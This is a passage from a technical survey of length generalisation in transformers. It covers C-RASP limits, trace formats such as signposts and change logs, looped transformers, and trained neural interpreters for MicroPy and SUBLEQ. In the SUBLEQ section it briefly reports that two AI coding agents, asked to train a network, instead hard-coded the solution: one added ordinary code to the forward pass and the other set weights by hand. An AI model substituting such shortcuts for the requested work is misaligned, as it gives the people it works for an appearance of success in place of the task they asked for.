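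Parity has no C-RASP program. On strings made only of ones, the correct answer alternates between odd and even as the string grows, but any C-RASP program gives the same answer on all sufficiently long strings. On a string of n ones, the count of any symbol is either 0 or n, so each comparison of these counts is a linear inequality such as 3n − 20 ≥ 0. The left side changes sign at most once as n increases, so beyond some length the comparison always gives the same result. A program can also count the positions where an earlier comparison held. Once the result of that comparison stops changing, the new count either stays constant or grows by one with each symbol, so the result of any comparison that uses it eventually stops changing too.

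Huang and colleagues extended C-RASP so that programs can also look back a fixed distance and run tests on positions, such as whether a position is even or odd. Testing the last position solves parity for strings containing only ones, but it doesn't help with strings in general. Suppose we surround every 1 with long runs of zeros, spaced so that every 1 passes the same position tests and no fixed look-back reaches from one 1 to the next. The position operations then give the same results around every 1, so the program can do no more than it could without them.

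They also proved that C-RASP can't copy arbitrary strings or add numbers of arbitrary length. A C-RASP program can carry only a fixed number of counts and the last few symbols from the first half of a sequence to the second. A count up to n takes about log₂ n bits, or 10 bits when n is 1,000, while copying an arbitrary 1,000-bit string requires carrying all 1,000 bits.

C-RASP even lacks a program for a simple memory task, which is to report the last symbol that wasn't a blank. Counts record how often each symbol occurred but not which came last. The constructions for automata described earlier rely on exactly this operation, so a transformer can represent it, but the theory does not predict that a trained one will extend it to longer inputs. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) links this result to the persistent errors that other researchers had found when transformers train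 on the task. (Kraus and colleagues apply C-RASP to traces as well.)

### What the guarantee assumes

Huang and colleagues proved that an idealised learner generalises to longer inputs on any task with a program in the extended version of C-RASP. For each context length n, the learner considers transformers that can handle n tokens. It keeps those that give the right output on every input of up to n/2 tokens, then chooses one that is close to the simplest. Their measure of complexity includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty for position-based attention between distant tokens. Once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs of up to n tokens.

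The proof works by elimination. A C-RASP program provides a solution of limited complexity for every n, so the learner never needs to choose a more complex one. Only finitely many algorithms fall within that limit, and each wrong one fails on some input of finite length. Once the training inputs are long enough to expose all these failures, only correct algorithms remain.

Unlike gradient descent, this learner sees every input up to the training length, always fits them perfectly, and can search all the allowed weights for a solution close to the simplest one. There are more than 10¹⁵ strings of exactly 50 bits alone. The learner also considers only transformers whose use of position depends on the distances between tokens, not on where the input starts. Huang and colleagues argue that ordinary random starting weights tend to keep the penalty for distant attention small, so standard training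 may share some of the learner's preferences, but they don't prove that it finds the same solutions.

The theorem also doesn't specify how large n has to be. It doesn't prove that transformers must fail on tasks without a C-RASP program when the test length is twice the training length, although a similar result holds if the test length can grow faster. Much of the case for using C-RASP to predict failure therefore comes from experiments.

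### How well the prediction holds

Huang and colleagues trained transformers in the usual way on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on lengths from 101 to 150. An answer counted as correct only if every prediction in the sequence was right. Of 17 regular languages from an earlier benchmark, 13 have programs in the extended version of C-RASP, including one made up of brackets nested up to 12 deep. The networks generalised to the longer inputs on these 13 languages and failed on the four that have no such program, including one that requires the difference between the numbers of zeros and ones to be a multiple of 3. Membership of circuit classes such as AC0 was a much worse predictor of whether the networks would generalise.

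In these experiments, copying different tokens generalised to longer inputs with learned position vectors but not without any position encoding. The theory predicts this because finding the next token requires looking one place back. So leaving out position encoding, which worked well for Nevermann and Gros, is not always best.

In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) give a procedure that determines whether any given regular language has a C-RASP program. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the language's syntactic monoid, an algebraic description of how strings change the state of the machine that recognises the language. The procedure shows that the language of strings built by repeating ab and bbaa in any order has a program, but the similar language built from ab and aabb does not.

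They then trained networks without position encoding on 125 regular languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. The networks had to give the state of the matching automaton after every symbol. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths for languages in C-RASP, but fell quickly for the others.

Because of how the researchers selected networks, the failures are more informative than the successes. For each language, they chose the network size and learning rate that did best on the longest test strings. They then tried up to 1,000 random starts to find five networks with perfect accuracy at the training lengths, and reported the best of the five in their main results. Even with this selection, networks failed on languages outside C-RASP. For languages inside it, the results show that training can find good solutions, but not that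 a typical run does.

*The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) reports a possible exception. C-RASP can compare only weighted sums of counts, so it can't test whether the square of the number of a's is at least the number of b's. Transformers trained on this task and on similar ones with higher powers still scored between 94% and 97% on a generalisation set. This suggests that C-RASP may exclude some tasks that transformers can extend to longer inputs fairly well. But most of the strings may be far from the boundary between yes and no, and then a rough approximation would also score highly.

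### Adding longer numbers

In 2021, Nogueira and colleagues found that models with between 50 million and 3 billion weights couldn't add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones. Using a larger model did not solve the problem, but training on 30-digit numbers allowed some generalisation to 60 digits.

Two things make addition in the usual notation hard for a language model. Carries move from right to left, but the model writes from left to right, so it has to work out all the carries before it can write the first digit. It also has to match each digit with the digit in the same place in the other number, which requires arithmetic on positions.

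Zhou and colleagues changed the format to remove both difficulties. They wrote the answer with its lowest digit first, so that each new digit depends only on two input digits and the carry. They also put a label before each digit, so that 54 + 37 becomes a5b4 + a3b7, with the answer b1a9. The network can find matching digits by their shared label. They tested the network on 50-digit sums with the longest possible chains of carries. When the training numbers had more than 40 digits, most runs got these sums completely right.

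With labels but the answer in normal order, the networks failed on the same sums. They succeeded when the training data contained equal proportions of short and long carry chains. Random sums rarely contain long chains, so a network trained on them can rely on a rule that uses only the next few digits. All these methods require someone who understands addition, because the labels supply the alignment, the reversed answer supplies the order of the steps, and the balanced data rule out a known shortcut.

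Position coupling and Abacus embeddings, both from 2024, put the alignment into the position encoding instead. Digits with the same place value receive matching position information, so the text needs no labels. This builds in about as much knowledge of addition as the labels do. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) builds in the number of steps needed for each problem size. The network repeats the same layers that many times and trains only on final answers. It generalised better than the standard methods on addition, copying and parity.

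Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) object in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* that such changes are specific to the task and may not suit general-purpose models. They kept a standard architecture, with 14 million weights and no position encoding, and changed the training procedure instead. The network first trained on two million correct sums of numbers with 1 to 16 digits, written with the lowest digit first. It then answered 50,000 sums of 17-digit numbers, and its unchecked answers became training data for the next round. Each further round added one digit. The network eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

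This method builds in less knowledge of addition, but it still requires the reversed format and someone to arrange the problems by difficulty. It is also a weaker kind of length generalisation. In each round, the network only has to handle numbers one digit longer than those it has trained on, so by the time it adds 100-digit numbers, it has trained on numbers nearly that long. It no longer needs correct answers for the longer sums, but its own answers must be almost free of errors at each step because they become training data. For multiplication and for finding paths through mazes, errors built up until the method failed, unless Lee and colleagues filtered the network's answers by length or by majority vote.

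### How long must the training strings be?

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proved that no algorithm can calculate, in general, how long the training inputs must be for a learned algorithm to work on longer ones. The result holds even for a perfect learner that knows the maximum size of the target program and sees every string up to some length. For any two programs within that size limit that behave differently, the learner must see a string on which they differ. A sufficient length always exists because there are only finitely many such programs, but it grows faster than any computable function of the size limit, even for C-RASP programs that nest counts only two deep.

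The proof turns equations into C-RASP programs. The numbers of x's, y's and z's in a string stand for the values of x, y and z. A program can check that x + y = z by comparing counts. To check that x · y = z, it accepts only strings with y blocks, each with as many z's as there are x's. Blocks of a second letter separate these blocks, and the program checks each block's size by tracking the difference between the two letters' counts. Combining such checks turns any polynomial equation into a program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. If the required training length were computable, running the program on every string up to that length would show whether a solution exists. Matiyasevich's answer to Hilbert's tenth problem shows that no algorithm can do this for every equation, so the length is not computable.

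The result applies to transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. If attention also rounds its numbers, the network can count only up to a fixed threshold. Yang and colleagues proved that the required length is then at most exponential in the size of the network. Some tasks need strings that long. For example, the rule "accept if there are at least 2²⁰ a's" gives the same answers as "never accept" on every string of fewer than 2²⁰ (about a million) symbols.

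*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) had earlier found a computable bound for a restricted class of two-layer C-RASP programs. The bound grows roughly as Tᴷ, where T limits the size of the program's constants and K is the number of attention heads. This is consistent with the later result because the restricted class excludes programs that compare a count with a constant, such as one that checks that brackets are never nested more than four deep.

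These theorems rule out a general formula that takes the size of a transformer with unrounded attention and returns a safe training length. They describe the worst case, so they don't imply that majority needs long training strings or that a particular network will fail. Yang and colleagues suggest that the bounds help explain why accuracy always seems to fall at some length in experiments. That is possible, but the programs behind the proof encode difficult equations, and failures on simple tasks may have more to do with how gradient descent works.

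*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives more practical guidance for a fixed amount of training data. It studies transformers with fixed precision throughout and proves bounds that depend on both the number of training strings and their length. Below a certain length, the bounds guarantee nothing, however many strings there are. Just above that length, the number of strings needed can be enormous, but a moderate increase in length can reduce that number exponentially.

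One task is to detect whether a string contains every letter of a 15-letter alphabet. A random string of 15 letters contains all of them about three times in a million, so the answer is almost always no. At 60 letters, about 78% of random strings contain them all, which makes positive examples hundreds of thousands of times more common.

The proofs again assume an idealised learner, which draws weights at random until they fit the training data. But Henry and colleagues also trained transformers with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, and tested them on strings five times as long as those in training. For the same total number of training tokens, fewer, longer strings often gave much better results. More complex tasks needed both longer strings and more of them, while the size of the trained network made little difference. The constants in the bounds are too large to give a realistic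 training length for any particular model, so researchers still have to find that length by experiment.

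## Does writing out the steps extend an algorithm to longer computations?

Training a model to write out a trace of every intermediate result might avoid many of these problems. The model then only needs to learn one small step, and a longer problem just takes more repetitions of that step. Proofs described earlier show that traces make some algorithms easier to learn at a fixed length, but they don't establish whether the model keeps repeating the step correctly once the trace is longer than any in its training.

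Abbe and colleagues tested this with their ring graphs. They trained a model to write a trace that followed the links from one marked point until it reached the other marked point or returned to its start. Every graph had 24 points, so test inputs were no longer than training inputs, but the path took 6 steps in training and 12 in the test. The model quickly reached perfect accuracy on the 6-step problems but failed on the 12-step ones.

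### Copying and finding the latest value

A step is only simple if the model can find the information it needs, and this gets harder as the trace grows. In many traces, the model rewrites the whole state at every step, such as the order of five cups or the contents of a tape, so it has to copy long strings. As described earlier, copying is difficult when tokens repeat, and traces repeat many tokens because most of the state stays the same from one step to the next.

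A trace can avoid copying by recording only the new values, but then the model has to find the latest value of each cell. Suppose the trace records that cell 2 became A, then B, then A again. All three entries match cell 2 equally well, so attention tends to average over them, and the average doesn't show which came last. The proofs of Turing completeness described earlier avoid this with hard attention, but no C-RASP program can do even the similar task of reporting the last non-blank symbol.

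### What a fixed vocabulary rules out

Kraus and colleagues proved that these obstacles limit traces of any length. They studied traces that a C-RASP program can write one token at a time, because C-RASP is a good guide to the tasks on which transformers generalize to longer inputs. They showed that if the vocabulary is fixed, every yes-or-no task that such a program can solve is in TC0, the class that limits what a transformer can compute in a single forward pass.

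The proof, like the earlier argument about copying, relies on the fact that a C-RASP program can carry forward only a fixed number of counts and the last few symbols of the input. This summary determines every token of the trace, and therefore the answer. The number of possible summaries grows only polynomially with input length, so a circuit can calculate the counts with majority gates and look up the answer in a built-in table.

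The trace can still help, because the table may contain answers that take a very long computation to find. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that C-RASP traces can carry out any computation on inputs in which only the number of each symbol matters, such as a whole number written as a row of a's. The traces can't recognise palindromes, a simple task in which order matters.

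Under the usual conjectures, the cup problem and Boolean formula evaluation are outside TC0, so no C-RASP program can write a trace that solves them at every length. Kraus and colleagues proved that Huang and colleagues' idealised learner fails on such tasks at infinitely many training lengths if the test traces can be long enough compared with the training traces. The theorem doesn't imply that a network must fail at twice its training length. It covers transformers with absolute position encodings or none, and Kraus and colleagues expect the same failure with RoPE and ALiBi.

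This is compatible with Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that a trace proportional to the length of the input is enough for the cup problem. Their proof shows only that suitable weights exist, while the theorem of Kraus and colleagues concerns whether a learner that has seen only short traces is guaranteed to continue them correctly.

*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine by writing a trace whose length is proportional to the input length plus the number of steps. But the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the longest run the transformer has to handle, so longer runs need a different network. The proof therefore leaves open whether a network trained on short runs would work on long ones.

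### Signposts and a log of changes

Kraus and colleagues get past the TC0 limit by letting the vocabulary grow with the problem. They give each tape cell its own token, called a signpost, and record both the old and new values for each change.

Suppose a tape has three cells containing A, B and A. With signposts, the input becomes A ⟨1⟩ B ⟨2⟩ A ⟨3⟩. The table shows five steps of a Turing machine on this tape. The last column shows the whole tape to help the reader and is not part of the trace.

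| Step | Cell under the head | Log entry | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⟨1⟩ | keep | A B A |
| 2 | ⟨2⟩ | B → A | A A A |
| 3 | ⟨3⟩ | keep | A A A |
| 4 | ⟨2⟩ | A → B | A B A |
| 5 | ⟨1⟩ | A → B | B B A |

At step 6 the head returns to cell ⟨2⟩, and the model has to work out which symbol is there. For each symbol, it calculates

balance = (1 if the cell started with this symbol, otherwise 0) + (changes to it) − (changes from it).

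Cell ⟨2⟩ started with B, changed from B once and changed to B once, so the balance for B is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The balance for A is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the cell contains B. The balance is always 1 for the current symbol and 0 for every other, so the model can get the current symbol by counting entries, without finding the latest one. If the log contained only new values, this cell would have one A and one B, and the counts wouldn't determine which came last.

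Once the model has the symbol and the machine's state, it can apply the machine's rule. It writes the log entry, the new state and the new signpost, followed by a separator. The new signpost is either the same as the previous one or next to it in the numbering. Each step takes four tokens, so 1,000 steps take 4,000 tokens plus the final output.

C-RASP can't match tokens from an unlimited vocabulary, so Kraus and colleagues used an extension called C*-RASP, which can check whether two signposts are the same or differ by a fixed amount. They proved that a C*-RASP program can write such a trace for any Turing machine. An idealised learner will therefore generalise to longer runs once its training traces are long enough. Like the earlier guarantee for C-RASP, this one doesn't cover gradient descent or specify how long the traces must be.

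A real model can't have infinitely many tokens, but Kraus and colleagues point out that a context window of N tokens needs only N/2 signposts. To train the model on signposts that only long inputs would normally use, they start the numbering at a random point. A three-cell tape, for example, might have the signposts ⟨57⟩, ⟨58⟩ and ⟨59⟩.

### Signposts and logs in trained networks

Kraus and colleagues then trained transformers with 25 million weights on problems of length up to 30 and tested them up to length 60. For parity, they compared two kinds of trace. The ordinary trace gives the running answer after every bit, so for 0010100 it reads E E O O E E E, where E means even and O means odd. The value-change trace starts with E and adds a token only when the answer changes, which gives E O E. A C-RASP program can write the shorter trace by alternating E and O until the trace has one more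 token than the input has ones. Networks trained on value-change traces generalised well to 60 bits, while those trained on ordinary traces failed.

On Boolean formulas, signposts greatly improved accuracy at longer lengths. Kraus and colleagues also trained networks to track five objects through a series of swaps, a version of the cup problem. With signposts alone, the networks generalised to about 1.7 times the training length (roughly 50 swaps), and adding a log of changes improved the results further. When they raised the training length to 50, the parity and Boolean results were similar, but the networks generalised on the swapping task in only one run.

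To see why the networks failed, Kraus and colleagues looked at the first error in each trace on a simpler swapping task with two kinds of object. Signposts greatly reduced copying errors, but at longer lengths the networks still often computed the new state incorrectly. The log of changes kept these errors rare. This is good evidence that each device addresses the problem it was designed for.

These results show what training can achieve rather than what it usually achieves. For each format, Kraus and colleagues tried seven random starts with each of three training settings, then kept the three runs that did best on a set of problems that included longer ones. They also gave the network a lot of help. In the Boolean task, the signposts mark which parts of the formula each operator combines and in what order, so much of the parsing is already done. In the swapping task, they weighted errors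 on some important tokens three or seven times as heavily as errors on others.

They also tested similar formats on three older open-weight language models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.3-70B, without training them further. Each prompt contained five worked examples and used ordinary numbers as signposts. On 100 problems at each length (10, 15, 20, 25 and 30), signposts generally improved accuracy on Boolean formulas and swaps, with larger gains on longer problems. Without signposts, the models sometimes did worse than random guessing on long problems because they stopped following the instructions.

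In another test, the same models read short programs that repeatedly assigned new values to variables, and had to give the final values without writing any steps. All three models did much better when comments in the programs showed each change, such as "node_b: 1 -> 0". But each comment also repeats the new value, which may account for some of the gain.

### Other ways to write the steps

Abbe and colleagues solve the latest-value problem with an inductive scratchpad, in which the model writes each state using only the question and the state immediately before it. They hide earlier states from attention and renumber the positions, so the model processes every step as if it were the first. A model trained this way on 6-step paths in the ring graphs could follow 12-step ones. MicroPy, described earlier, similarly deletes finished steps to keep its input short.

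Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, chose instead to make copying more reliable. Each step of a Turing Program is a copy of the previous one with a few small changes. In this format, the trace for 457 + 38 is

457+38 | 45h+3i(1,5) | 4f+d(0,95) | e+^(0,495) | 495

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the digits that the model is adding. In the second entry, h and i stand for 7 and 8. Their sum is 15, so the brackets contain a carry of 1 and a result digit of 5. The next step drops these two digits and adds 5 + 3 + 1 = 9. The symbol ^ marks a number with no digits left.

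Hou and colleagues used a position encoding called Hard-ALiBi, in which some attention heads can attend only to the nearest few tokens and the rest can attend to all tokens but get no position information. Four of the five researchers had earlier found that this encoding helps transformers copy longer strings. But the format rewrites the numbers at every step, so adding two 100-digit numbers takes about 16,000 tokens.

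Jiang and colleagues kept the vocabulary fixed and changed the position encoding. They proved that C-RASP traces can carry out any computation on any input if the transformer has a particular relative position encoding, which is the same for every task. The trace first adds padding until the sequence's length is a number that encodes the order of the input's symbols. The model then simulates a counter machine, a simple computer whose memory is a few whole numbers. Kraus and colleagues note that this can take many more steps than simulating a Turing machine directly, and that nobody has yet trained a language model with such an encoding.

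| Design | Task | Longest training input | Test input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive scratchpad | Parity | 30 bits | 50 to 55 bits | Generalised, with the limit depending on the run |
| Inductive scratchpad, random spaces between digits | Addition | 10 digits | 18 digits | Generalised |
| Inductive scratchpad, shifted digits | Addition | 4 digits | 26 digits | Generalised |
| Turing Program | Addition | 50 digits | 100 digits | 98% |
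| Turing Program | Multiplication by a three-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Turing Program | Gradient descent for a linear model | 50 examples | 80 examples | Over 95%, allowing small rounding errors |
| Counter machine, special position encoding | Five arithmetic tasks in binary | 100 symbols | 300 symbols | 100% |
| Counter machine, no position encoding | The same five tasks | 100 symbols | 300 symbols | 0% |

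The five arithmetic tasks include recognising prime numbers and checking products. In every row, the researchers wrote the algorithm and its trace format themselves, so the network had to learn to carry out the steps but not to discover them.

Hou and colleagues also trained transformers on ten randomly generated Turing machines. The networks predicted the next tape almost perfectly for tapes two to three times as long as those in training. But the test covered only one step at a time, so it doesn't show that the networks could complete long runs, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that errors might build up. Their proof that transformers can represent Turing Programs also assumes that, for some fixed n, no sequence of n tokens appears twice in the input or while the machine runs. This excludes many ordinary computations, such as any that leave a long row of zeros on the tape.

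### Repeating the layers instead

A looped transformer can repeat a step without writing anything down. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, described earlier, sets the number of passes by the length of the problem and trains only on final answers. Training might require the repeated block of layers to finish one problem after five passes and another after six, which encourages it to learn a step that works at every pass.

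After training on inputs of up to about 20 bits, the looped network was nearly perfect on parity beyond 40 bits. It was also almost perfect at copying and binary addition on inputs about ten symbols longer than those in training, where ordinary next-token training failed. Addition worked without reversing the digits of the answer. The main help the network received in training was the number of passes to make on each problem, which someone has to work out from a known algorithm. At test time, it can instead use the output from the pass with the most confident predictions. This works well for addition and copying, where the answer stays the same for several passes after the network reaches it, but less well on tasks where further passes change the answer.

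These loops eventually fail too. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examines small looped transformers trained on inputs of at most 12 tokens to follow chains of relations, such as finding the employer of a person's mother. In a network of the kind just described, the position that gives the final answer held the current person or thing, and each pass applied the next relation. On inputs of 15 tokens, the researchers could read every intermediate result correctly from that position.

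On inputs of 30 tokens, the network got only 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 right. When Liang and colleagues replaced the internal state at the answer position with the state from the same problem cut to 20 tokens, accuracy on those steps rose to 83.6%. So the network could still apply the relations, but the state it was working from had deteriorated.

The networks also rarely recovered from mistakes. If each step has a 1% chance of an error that is never corrected, a 100-step computation succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The same arithmetic applies to written traces. Accuracy falls faster if errors become more likely later in the computation, as they did in these loops.

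Some of the networks gave correct answers on longer inputs without appearing to compute every intermediate result. One task starts with a number and repeatedly multiplies it by the next input and adds 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50. If a multiplier is 10, the result of that step depends only on the previous number's remainder after division by 5. A network can therefore discard information that the step-by-step method would keep. Liang and colleagues found networks that generalised to longer inputs on this task even though the early intermediate values were hard to read from their internal states. The test might have missed values stored in a form it couldn't detect, but success on longer inputs was clearly not enough to show that the network was following the intended steps.

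## Has a transformer been trained to run arbitrary programs?

Transformers have been trained to do this on a small scale. In 2026, two projects each trained a transformer to run programs a user puts in its input, and both networks ran whole programs they had never trained on. Unlike most of the networks in the previous section, these two can run a new algorithm without new training.

### Why one step is enough

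A network that executes one SUBLEQ instruction correctly in every memory state can run any program that fits in its memory. It can learn to do this from single steps alone, because each step leaves a valid state for the next.

This makes an interpreter a harder test than any single algorithm. A network trained to sort can rely on whatever the lists in its training data have in common. Programs have much less in common, and a tester can write new ones after training is over. A network trained as an interpreter can't memorise the answers either, because a machine with 32 memory cells of 8 bits each has 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible states.

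### Earlier neural interpreters

In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained a recurrent network to read a short Python program one character at a time and write what the program would print. One program sets j to 8,584, adds 920 to it eight times, then adds 1,500 and 7,567 and prints the result, 25,011. The training data contained programs and their outputs but no intermediate steps.

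The programs had to be simple because the network read each one only once. Loops could not contain other loops, and one factor in every multiplication had to be small. Training still worked best with a mixture of easy and hard programs, and accuracy fell as numbers got longer and expressions more deeply nested. Zaremba and Sutskever gave the network the correct earlier digits when they scored each digit of the answer, so it would probably have done worse if it had relied on its own earlier digits.

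Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, trained a recurrent network on example traces of each program's steps. The network repeatedly calls a subprogram or returns to the calling program. To add two numbers, for example, it calls a subprogram that adds one column, which calls others that write a digit and record the carry. A single network learned 21 programs and subprograms this way. However, each program was a learned vector in the network's library, not text that a user could supply, so teaching it a new program required new traces and more training.

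*Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) changed the traces so that programs call themselves. After adding one column, the addition program calls itself on the remaining columns. Each call starts with a blank internal state, so the network has no record of how many columns it has already added. Its next step depends only on the few symbols it currently reads, so there are finitely many cases to check. If the network handles all of them correctly, it adds numbers of any length correctly.

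Cai and colleagues used this argument to prove that their trained networks generalise perfectly. Such proofs about learned weights are rare. Theirs were possible because the network received only a few symbols at a time and because people wrote the recursive traces.

### MicroPy and its steps

Xu and colleagues also break programs into a finite set of small steps, but they use an ordinary transformer and put the program in its input as text. Their language, MicroPy, has procedures, variables, conditions and objects with attributes. It has no built-in arithmetic, and it represents a binary number as a chain of objects, each with a value (true or false) and a link to the next. A program that copies a number copies the first value, then calls itself on the next pair of objects if there is one.

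Every step is either a retrieval, such as looking up the value of a variable, or a rewrite, such as replacing a conditional expression with the branch that applies. Take the expression foo(bar(obj1)), where foo and bar both return their input unchanged. The input to the transformer lists the definitions, including these:

- Exp1 means bar(obj1).
- Exp2 means foo(Exp1).
- Exp4, the body of bar, means "look up x".

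The table shows the evaluation as far as the result of bar, leaving out some bookkeeping.

| What the model does | Working text before | Working text afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieves the meaning of Exp2 | Exp2 | foo(Exp1) |
| Retrieves the meaning of Exp1 | Exp1, inside the call to foo | bar(obj1) |
| Retrieves the definition of bar and sets x | bar(obj1) | x = obj1, then Exp4 |
| Retrieves the meaning of Exp4 | Exp4 | look up x |
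| Retrieves the value of x | look up x | obj1 |

In the first step, the model reads the definitions and the working text "Exp2" and has to write "foo(Exp1)" along with some markers. Code outside the transformer then replaces the old text with the new. The later call to foo follows the same pattern and also returns obj1.

Looking up x can be difficult because several unfinished procedures may each have a variable called x. The model has to find the most recent one, which is the latest-value problem described earlier.

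### How PENCIL erases finished work

The replacement follows a rule that Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, introduced to keep traces short. The model writes three kinds of marker. Using ⟨ for the start of a sub-computation, | for the start of its answer and ⟩ for the end, the rule is

C ⟨ T | A ⟩ → C A.

C is the earlier text, T is the working and A is the answer. For example, a model calculating 12 × 13 + 5 might write "product: ⟨ 12 × 10 = 120, 12 × 3 = 36 | 156 ⟩". As soon as it writes the closing "⟩", the outside code shortens this to "product: 156", and the model continues from there.

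Sub-computations can be nested, like procedure calls in an ordinary program. A sub-computation's answer can also start a new call. The old call disappears before the new one begins, so a procedure can repeat many times without accumulating unfinished calls.

Yang and colleagues trained transformers to decide whether logical formulas with "for all" and "there exists" are true, by trying values for each variable in turn. With ten variables, erasing parts of the trace cut the longest text the model had to handle from 151,661 tokens to 649. Models trained with erasure got every answer right at this size, while those that kept the whole trace got 73% right.

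Yang and colleagues also proved that a transformer of fixed size can use this rule to simulate any Turing machine. The number of tokens it writes grows in proportion to the machine's running time, but the longest text it has to read grows only in proportion to the memory the machine uses.

### Training the MicroPy interpreter

Xu and colleagues generated the training data with an ordinary MicroPy interpreter and two samplers. The first sampler writes random programs, runs them and turns their steps into training examples. Random programs rarely reach some situations, such as a variable lookup inside several nested conditions and procedure calls. The second sampler therefore chooses the situation first, builds a program that reaches it, and keeps only the step where it occurs. It sometimes puts the program inside a larger one to vary the surrounding text.

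The model was a standard transformer with ten layers and 59.5 million weights. It trained on about 500 billion tokens, which took roughly a week on eight graphics processors. No training program took more than 128 steps, where each step is one line of the trace. Xu and colleagues then tested the model on programs they wrote themselves.

| Task | Size | Programs | Longest run, in steps | Longest input, in tokens |
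|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying bits | 2 to 10 bits | 9 | 422 | 725 |
| Flipping bits | 2 to 10 bits | 9 | 572 | 774 |
| Addition | 2 to 10 bits | 9 | 2,365 | 1,514 |
| Multiplication | 2 to 10 bits | 9 | 7,552 | 2,197 |
| Checking a solution to a logical formula | 2 to 4 variables | 36 | 628 | 1,398 |
| Finding a solution to a logical formula | 2 to 4 variables | 180 | 5,020 | 2,091 |

The model predicted every token correctly on all 252 programs, about 225,000 steps in total. This is very strong evidence that it learned reusable steps, because the longest run is 59 times as long as any in training and the test programs have little in common with random ones.

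The result is weaker evidence about longer inputs. The model was trained with a window of 4,096 tokens, and erasure kept every test input to 2,197 tokens or fewer. The model therefore ran thousands of steps, each on an input of a length covered in training. This avoids the fixed-vocabulary barrier described earlier, which applies to traces longer than those in training.

The 252 programs also cover only six tasks, with small inputs. Xu and colleagues trained the model from only one random start, so we don't know how often training succeeds. The model also can't run a program that needs more information at once than fits in the window, or more distinct names than the fixed vocabulary contains. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) proposes combining PENCIL's erasure with an external memory, which could ease the window limit.

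Two other experiments show how much the results depend on the training data. A model trained on too few long lists of pending changes got one object's name wrong when copying a list of 52 entries, writing obj182 instead of obj47. A model trained without procedures that take no inputs made seven errors in a program of 3,544 steps, all at calls to such procedures. The full training data fixed both problems. Xu and colleagues had anticipated these gaps because they designed the language, but there may be others they didn't anticipate.

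### The trained SUBLEQ machine

The other project came from Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who blogs as dimitrisp and had earlier worked on the SUBLEQ machine that Giannou and colleagues built by hand. He wanted to know whether gradient descent could find suitable weights instead. The task looked easy because an ordinary program can produce unlimited training examples, each by executing one instruction on a random state.

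It turned out not to be. One of his students tried for a couple of weeks and gave up. *Training-Looped-Transformers* (JackCai1206, 2023), a public code repository, describes a similar attempt with 16 layers and 100,000 training examples, and reports no success. When dimitrisp later gave the problem to two AI coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, standard training failed for both. Codex added ordinary code to the forward pass, and Claude Code set the weights by hand.

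Claude Code, with guidance from dimitrisp, eventually trained a working network, a standard transformer with six layers and 4.9 million weights. The machine had 32 memory cells, each holding a whole number from −128 to 127. The program and its data shared these cells, and each instruction has three addresses, so there was room for at most about ten instructions.

Several changes probably contributed to the success:

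- An earlier version had a separate token for each of about 65,000 numbers. The final one used 256 byte tokens, and dimitrisp thinks this may have mattered most.
- A curriculum introduced the task in stages.
- The training loss gave 100 times the usual weight to errors in the two positions that change, as described earlier.
- The network was wide. A narrower one with twice as many layers did much worse, although it also had only about half as many weights.

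There was no experiment that removed these changes one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

The trained network correctly executed all of about 3,700 unfamiliar single steps. It also got more than 99.5% of about 800 runs right, using programs for multiplication, division, square roots and Fibonacci numbers. The longest correct run computed the square root of 100 in 61 steps. The training data included single steps from multiplication programs but no complete runs.

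Almost all the errors were in copying. The network always got the changed positions right, but it occasionally altered one of the roughly 30 values that should have stayed the same. The MicroPy model with too little training on long lists made the same kind of mistake. In both systems, preserving the rest of the state was harder than computing the changes.

The small number range makes the arithmetic much easier. There are only 65,536 ways to subtract one 8-bit number from another, so the network may have memorised the answers instead of learning a method for subtraction. Codex attempted a version with numbers up to about 8 million. Its network learned to predict jumps and where to write, but it often got large results wrong and never reached the required 99% accuracy. Success at running unfamiliar programs with 8-bit numbers therefore doesn't show that the same training would work for larger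 numbers.

### How small errors add up

Uncorrected errors compound here as they do in looped networks and written traces. If each step has an independent chance ε of going wrong, a run of n steps is correct with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the longest SUBLEQ run, the longest MicroPy run and a program of a million steps.

| Errors per step | 61 steps | 7,552 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
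|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 54% | Almost never correct | Almost never correct |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% | 0.05% | Almost never correct |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.4% | 47% | Almost never correct |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 93% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.2% | 37% |

A program ten times as long needs an error rate per step about one-tenth as high to be as likely to run correctly. A million steps is a small computation for an ordinary processor, which executes billions of instructions per second.

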